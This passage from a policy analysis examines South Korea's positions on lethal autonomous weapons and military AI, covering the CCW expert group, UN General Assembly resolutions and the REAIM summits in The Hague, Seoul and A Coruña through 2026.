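Supporters of the draft articles can point to the empty strip, where the gun could hurt almost no civilians. A weapon's danger to civilians depends heavily on where and when an army uses it, and a ban would remove the gun even from places like this. It might also rule out a weapon that is more accurate than the alternative. The draft addresses this by stating that commanders "may need to consider" an autonomous weapon if using it would itself be a precaution. A ban would also need a line between banned and permitted weapons that still works as technology changes. The GGE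 concluded in 2018 that autonomy is a spectrum, and that a threshold based on technical criteria alone could be hard to set. Governments that already own such weapons are also more likely to accept rules on using them than an order to give them up.

This approach is weak because it depends so heavily on what a commander expects before switching the gun on. If the commander expects no civilians and the gun kills a family crossing that night, the attack may still have been lawful. Outsiders would rarely learn what the commander knew. Under a ban, nobody would have to make that forecast, because a person would have to look at the target before the gun fired. Human Rights Watch argues that a treaty could also settle the dispute over how much human control is enough, and cites the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions as precedents.

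A ban would not be easy to verify either, because a password may be all that stops an operator from switching a turret from its lawful mode to its unlawful one. It would also bind only the states that joined, and South Korea has not joined the convention that bans cluster munitions.

The ban is clearly better in the case of a lone person on foot, and it gives up little. The draft articles make most sense for a mass attack. States could combine the two by allowing automatic fire at people only when an operator could not keep up, although an army under attack would decide when that was. Whatever rules they choose, states can also decide separately whether to make them binding. They could put the content of the draft articles into a binding treaty, but the six did not propose that.

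### What South Korea told the Secretary-General

In December 2023 the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views on LAWS. South Korea's reply of 24 May 2024, printed in the UN's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), is the fullest statement of its own position. The reply refers to a later revision of the six-state draft for the country's "basic position". It also supports the "two-tier approach" in the GGE's 2023 report, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the others.

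Austria and South Korea can both support a two-tier approach because each has a different idea of which weapons the first tier would prohibit. South Korea would prohibit weapons that by their nature cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which already forbids armies to use them. Advocates of a treaty would also prohibit weapons without meaningful human control, including some that an army might be able to use lawfully.

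South Korea wrote in its submission that a degree of human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for complying with IHL, and that whether it is needed depends on the case. This is hard to reconcile with the "necessity" of human control, judgement and involvement that it had endorsed in October 2022. The two positions may be compatible if a commander's decision to deploy the weapon counts as involvement, since South Korea still wanted a responsible chain of human command throughout a weapon's life. Someone would then be accountable for the attack even if no person chose the target. The submission does not mention the 2015 concern about removing meaningful human control.

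In its reply in the same report, Russia saw no convincing grounds for any new limits and dismissed "meaningful human control" as a politicised phrase, but wrote that humans should have control over how these weapons operate, in whatever form each state prefers. South Korea was more willing than Russia to discuss new rules but committed itself to less on the need for human involvement.

### The General Assembly and the veto in Geneva

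The General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters of a treaty have used it to put pressure on the CCW. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons received 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024 (Podar, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, 2024). The third resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In 2026, 163 states supported a fourth in the First Committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

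The three resolutions concern the diplomatic process and do not regulate any weapon. The first led to the Secretary-General's report, and the second arranged informal consultations for 2025. The third called on CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), so the drafting still remained with the CCW.

South Korea set out its reservations jointly with other states. In a working paper of November 2024, it gave its position on the consultations by referring readers to a joint explanation of vote, a statement in which governments give their reasons for voting as they did (Republic of Korea, 2024). It looked forward to the meeting as a contribution to the GGE's mandate. A year later it cited another joint explanation, this time of its position on the "way forward" (Republic of Korea, 2025). Neither paper states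 how South Korea voted, but in both it made clear that it saw the Assembly's discussions as an aid to the GGE, not a replacement.

In the 2025 paper, South Korea called the GGE "the most appropriate forum" and wanted future discussions to stay within the CCW. It praised the convention's balance between security and humanitarian concerns, and its flexibility in dealing with new technology. With a year of the GGE's mandate left, it asked members to concentrate on that mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". In September 2025, 42 other states that wanted to move faster had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the "rolling text", a working draft that the GGE's Dutch chair kept revising during the talks. South Korea had called that draft "highly valuable" in 2024.

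The main argument for the CCW is that its members include military powers that might refuse to join a treaty written elsewhere by willing states. Such a treaty would not bind them, and South Korea has more reason than most states to worry about rules that its adversaries ignore. Critics reply that the consensus rule lets those same powers control the result. Human Rights Watch complains that texts are therefore often weakened to what every state will accept.

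South Korea's paper supports the critics in part, because in it the government regrets that recent annual meetings of the CCW have not fully served their purpose and that members cut the 2025 meeting to a single day. South Korea also condemns Russia's war against Ukraine in the paper. Both governments want the subject to stay in the CCW, and Russia told the Secretary-General that moving it to another forum would be "counterproductive". But they want different things from the talks, and the consensus rule serves Russia better because a state that wants no new rules can block them by withholding its consent.

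### The GGE's last session and the 2026 Review Conference

The GGE held the last session of its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and ran over by a day. On Saturday 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines LAWS, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. This was real progress after more than twelve years of discussion. In 2024, Russia had cited the lack of an agreed definition as one of its difficulties.

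In November, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow the GGE's mandate. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations and asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to open negotiations. Russia blocked them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

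On 21 November members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and activists blamed the United States as well as Russia.

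The result is close to what South Korea had asked for a year earlier. The talks remain in the CCW and have not been rushed. The new mandate gives members two years to produce something more definite than further discussion, but South Korea does not have to accept any rule the group produces, and any of the other 127 members can block its adoption.

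## The 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul and the UN resolutions on military AI

South Korea and the Netherlands have built a second diplomatic process alongside the CCW talks. It covers all military AI, from logistics to nuclear command. Since 2023 it has produced three summit declarations and three General Assembly resolutions, none of them legally binding.

### The first summit in The Hague

Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first REAIM summit to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call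 to Action* (2023).

Manoj Harjani explains in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) that the two governments wanted a broader discussion than the one on LAWS. A program that recommends targets to a commander is not a LAWS, because a person still orders the attack, but a bad recommendation can get people killed. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) gives the recent example of US forces using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026.

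The 2023 REAIM summit closed with a Call to Action of 25 short paragraphs. In it, governments promised to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use military AI, and invited one another to draw up national strategies. They also warned that a state may fall behind militarily if it adopts AI too slowly, or cause accidental harm if it adopts it too early. The word "weapon" does not appear in the text, although the REAIM process began with a motion about a weapons treaty.

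GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that 57 states supported the Call to Action, including China, the United States and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The Dutch foreign minister put the number at more than 60 (Hoekstra, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). The Netherlands also set up a Global Commission of experts to work out how governments should define and regulate military AI.

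### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries ran the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Earlier that year the organisers had held regional workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online one for Europe and North America. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank.

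Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul chaired a ministerial roundtable. Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun called AI a "double-edged sword" that could make targeting more accurate but could also malfunction and start an unintended conflict, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

Korean companies demonstrated military AI in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel. According to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the companies benefited by learning more about responsible use and by promoting their products to visitors from around the world. Dutch organisers had offered companies a similar showcase in The Hague. Still, South Korea was hosting talks on norms for a technology its arms industry wants to export, so it had a commercial reason to prefer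 norms that allow sales.

### What the Blueprint for Action asks

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has 20 paragraphs covering peace and security, responsible use, and future governance. No paragraph obliges an army to change how it uses a weapon. Endorsing governments mostly "affirm", "recognize" or "stress" things. They "commit" three times, each time to further discussion or to cooperation on building expertise.

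On peace and security (paragraphs 1 to 6), the endorsing states list benefits such as greater precision and better monitoring of arms control agreements, along with the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. They single out five uses: AI-enabled weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. They also stress the need to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states or to non-state actors such as terrorist groups.

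The strongest wording concerns nuclear weapons. The states call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. The word "informing" extends the clause beyond the launch to software that advises a leader or warns of an incoming attack. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by agreeing, but the clause was also endorsed by four states that have them, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan.

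In paragraphs 7 to 12, on the responsible use of AI, the states declare that humans remain responsible and accountable for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility and accountability to machines. They acknowledge that "appropriate human involvement" needs to continue in the development, deployment and use of AI, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of ...".

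The Blueprint's wording on human involvement is much weaker than a requirement of meaningful human control, because each government decides what is appropriate and a measure can "relate to" control without securing it. If South Korea's army switched a border turret to automatic fire, it could argue that the commander's decision to do so was appropriate involvement. Four months before the summit, South Korea had told the UN Secretary-General that the law of war does not always require human involvement, and it could endorse the Blueprint without changing that position.

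The Blueprint gives legal reviews half a sentence, in which the states "encourage the development of effective legal review procedures". Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires the states that joined it to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Harjani, in the RSIS commentary, points out that few countries have the capacity for such reviews and that the protocol does not lay down a method. Software that many units use for many purposes is also harder to review than a missile. The Blueprint does not suggest a review method either, though one would have helped.

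In paragraph 10, the states commit only to discussing testing, verification, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training. In paragraph 12, they add that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation.

The paragraphs on future governance (13 to 20) call for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach", help for developing countries and more discussion of how armies handle data. They describe REAIM, the GGE and other forums as complementary.

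Unlike the Call to Action, the Blueprint includes a list of high-impact uses and covers legal reviews, weapons of mass destruction and nuclear decisions. However, South Korean officials told Reuters that it covers much of the same ground as the US government's declaration on military AI (Lee, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*). The co-hosts hoped to add a discussion that no single country dominated.

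### The states that did not endorse it

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint. About 30 others that had sent representatives did not, including China, India and Israel. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025.

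China's refusal mattered most, since it had supported the Call to Action and sent a delegation to the ministerial roundtable in Seoul. The explanations for it come from outside observers. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports a suspicion that China wants to adopt military AI as fast as possible and is wary of any framework that might slow it down while US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. The foundation also suggests that China prefers UN-led processes to those it thinks the West dominates. At the roundtable, Chinese delegates pointed to China's own Global Initiative for AI Governance, launched in 2023.

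The nuclear clause was probably not the obstacle. Two months later, on the sidelines of a summit in Lima, the leaders of China and the United States agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

Some supporters of the Blueprint made only modest claims for it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called it a concrete step, but then wrote on X that "there are no principles and agreements yet". Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) defended the slow pace, arguing that moving too fast carries a very high risk that many countries will not take part.

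### The third summit, in Spain

Support fell at the next summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026 after a delay of several months. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed the outcome document on the final day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the number at 40. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, including South Korea. The United States and China both opted out, making this the first REAIM text that neither endorsed.

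REAIM's *Pathways to Action* is the most practical of the three documents. Its recommendations include risk assessments before deployment, audit trails, and a senior official in each government responsible for military AI. It omits the earlier nuclear clause.

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures relating to control over force | Decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it; the degree of involvement depends on context |
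| Legal reviews | Not mentioned | States should develop procedures | States should conduct reviews, in line with their existing obligations |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Not mentioned | AI should not contribute to their spread | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear decisions | Not mentioned | Human control and involvement | Not mentioned |
| Endorsed by | About 60 states, including the US and China | 61 states, including the US | 45 states, without the US or China |

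Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Delegates also said that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries press ahead. These causes are hard to separate because the text became more specific just as relations between the main powers deteriorated, and either change could have discouraged governments from signing.

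RSIS finds the loss of the nuclear clause unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That can't be the whole explanation, because four of them had accepted such a clause in Seoul. Still, their votes at the UN suggest reluctance. In December 2025 the United States, France and the United Kingdom voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. According to the UN, the resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. But the three may have objected to another part of it, which placed demands specifically on nuclear powers.

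### The Korean–Dutch resolutions

South Korea and the Netherlands had by then taken their ideas to the General Assembly, where no single state, including China, could block them. The First Committee approved their first resolution, on military AI and its implications for international peace and security, in November 2024. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* gives the vote as 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and requested a report from the Secretary-General, which came out in June 2025.

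Governments submitted their views for that report. South Korea limited its submission to "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" because the resolution had asked for this. States had already given the Secretary-General their views on LAWS a year earlier, under a different resolution, and the GGE was dealing with the subject. South Korea's submission therefore covers tools such as surveillance and decision-support systems. South Korea argues that AI can help an army distinguish combatants from civilians and estimate civilian harm from an attack, but concedes that people may rely on such systems too much.

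The submission's position on rules is close to what South Korea had said about LAWS in 2018. The government wrote that it would be "premature" to create legally binding instruments before states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is, and warned that overly restrictive discussions could stifle innovation. Much of the rest repeats the Blueprint almost word for word, including its encouragement of confidence-building and risk-reduction measures, but omits the legal reviews that come first in the same list. The exclusion of LAWS may explain this omission, though armies also have to review weapons that a person controls.

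The second resolution added a meeting. South Korea's deputy ambassador to the UN described it as part of a "step-by-step process" and said the resolution had more than 60 co-sponsors (Kim (2025), in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*). The First Committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 to 5.

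This time the United States, which had voted yes in 2024, voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation feared a global regime that would bring "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution provided for three days of informal talks and, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a factual summary of them. Because the text itself imposed no controls, South Korea's closest ally was objecting to where the process might lead.

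The talks, the first UN gathering on the subject, took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill people. They did not agree on any of the proposals, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, according to Klare. Most participants wanted further consultations, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do next.

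The result was a third resolution, which 171 states supported in the First Committee on 30 October 2026. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The dialogue may come closer to the permanent forum that REAIM's Global Commission recommended in 2025 and the governments in A Coruña left out of their text. But so far, each resolution has led to another round of discussion.

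### Do voluntary norms delay a treaty?

South Korea has called binding rules premature for both LAWS and other military AI. A sceptic could therefore see the summits and resolutions as a way to appear active while delaying a treaty. REAIM's origin gives this view some support, since the motion in the Dutch parliament called for work on a treaty, but its first result was a declaration that does not mention weapons. Small delegations also lack the time to attend every meeting and have to choose between them.

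States' behaviour since then suggests that most do not treat the two as alternatives. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support of the separate resolution on autonomous weapons in 2026, almost as many as supported the Korean–Dutch one. Seven governments proposed opening treaty negotiations in the CCW that November, and four of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) have also endorsed the Pathways to Action. The Associated Press reported that Russian opposition weakened the outcome of that meeting. More attention from South Korean or Dutch diplomats would probably not have changed that.

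The charge is more persuasive against South Korea alone, because the REAIM process lets its government present itself as a leader on responsible military AI without accepting a limit on any weapon. However, REAIM did not cause South Korea's reluctance to accept such limits, which predates the first summit by at least five years.

Supporters of the process can point out that the CCW leaves a lot out. A treaty on LAWS would probably not apply if South Korea's air force used software to recognise targets and a pilot then decided whether to attack. It would probably not cover AI in cyber operations or nuclear command either. The CCW also has only 128 members, so at least 43 of the states that voted for the 2026 resolution do not belong to it. Many of these are small or poor countries, and the regional workshops before Seoul gave such countries a chance to develop a position. RSIS rejects the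 suggestion that the UN resolutions drew support away from the summits. The same two governments lead both, and the resolutions take the summits' ideas to more states.

This is a good argument for discussing military AI outside the CCW, but it does not show that the discussion restrains anyone. The resolutions have the widest support but call for little beyond further talks, while the more specific text from A Coruña has 45 endorsements. Non-binding norms can still influence governments if other states notice and object when a government ignores them. But "appropriate human involvement" is too vague for states to tell when it has been violated.

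In January 2025, Harjani criticised the Blueprint for coming without guidance on how to carry it out, an institution to help or money, although legal reviews and testing require trained staff. Harjani proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and suggested that endorsing states fund the Global Commission to support them. A year later, the Pathways to Action supplied some of the missing guidance but no funding.

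In the summer of 2026 UNIDIR founded a centre on AI, peace and security, and in October it announced a forum on military AI there, along with voluntary guidelines for industry. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all helped fund the centre. The United States and Russia had voted against the Korean–Dutch resolution less than a year before. They are evidently willing to pay for research and discussion as long as neither leads to binding rules.
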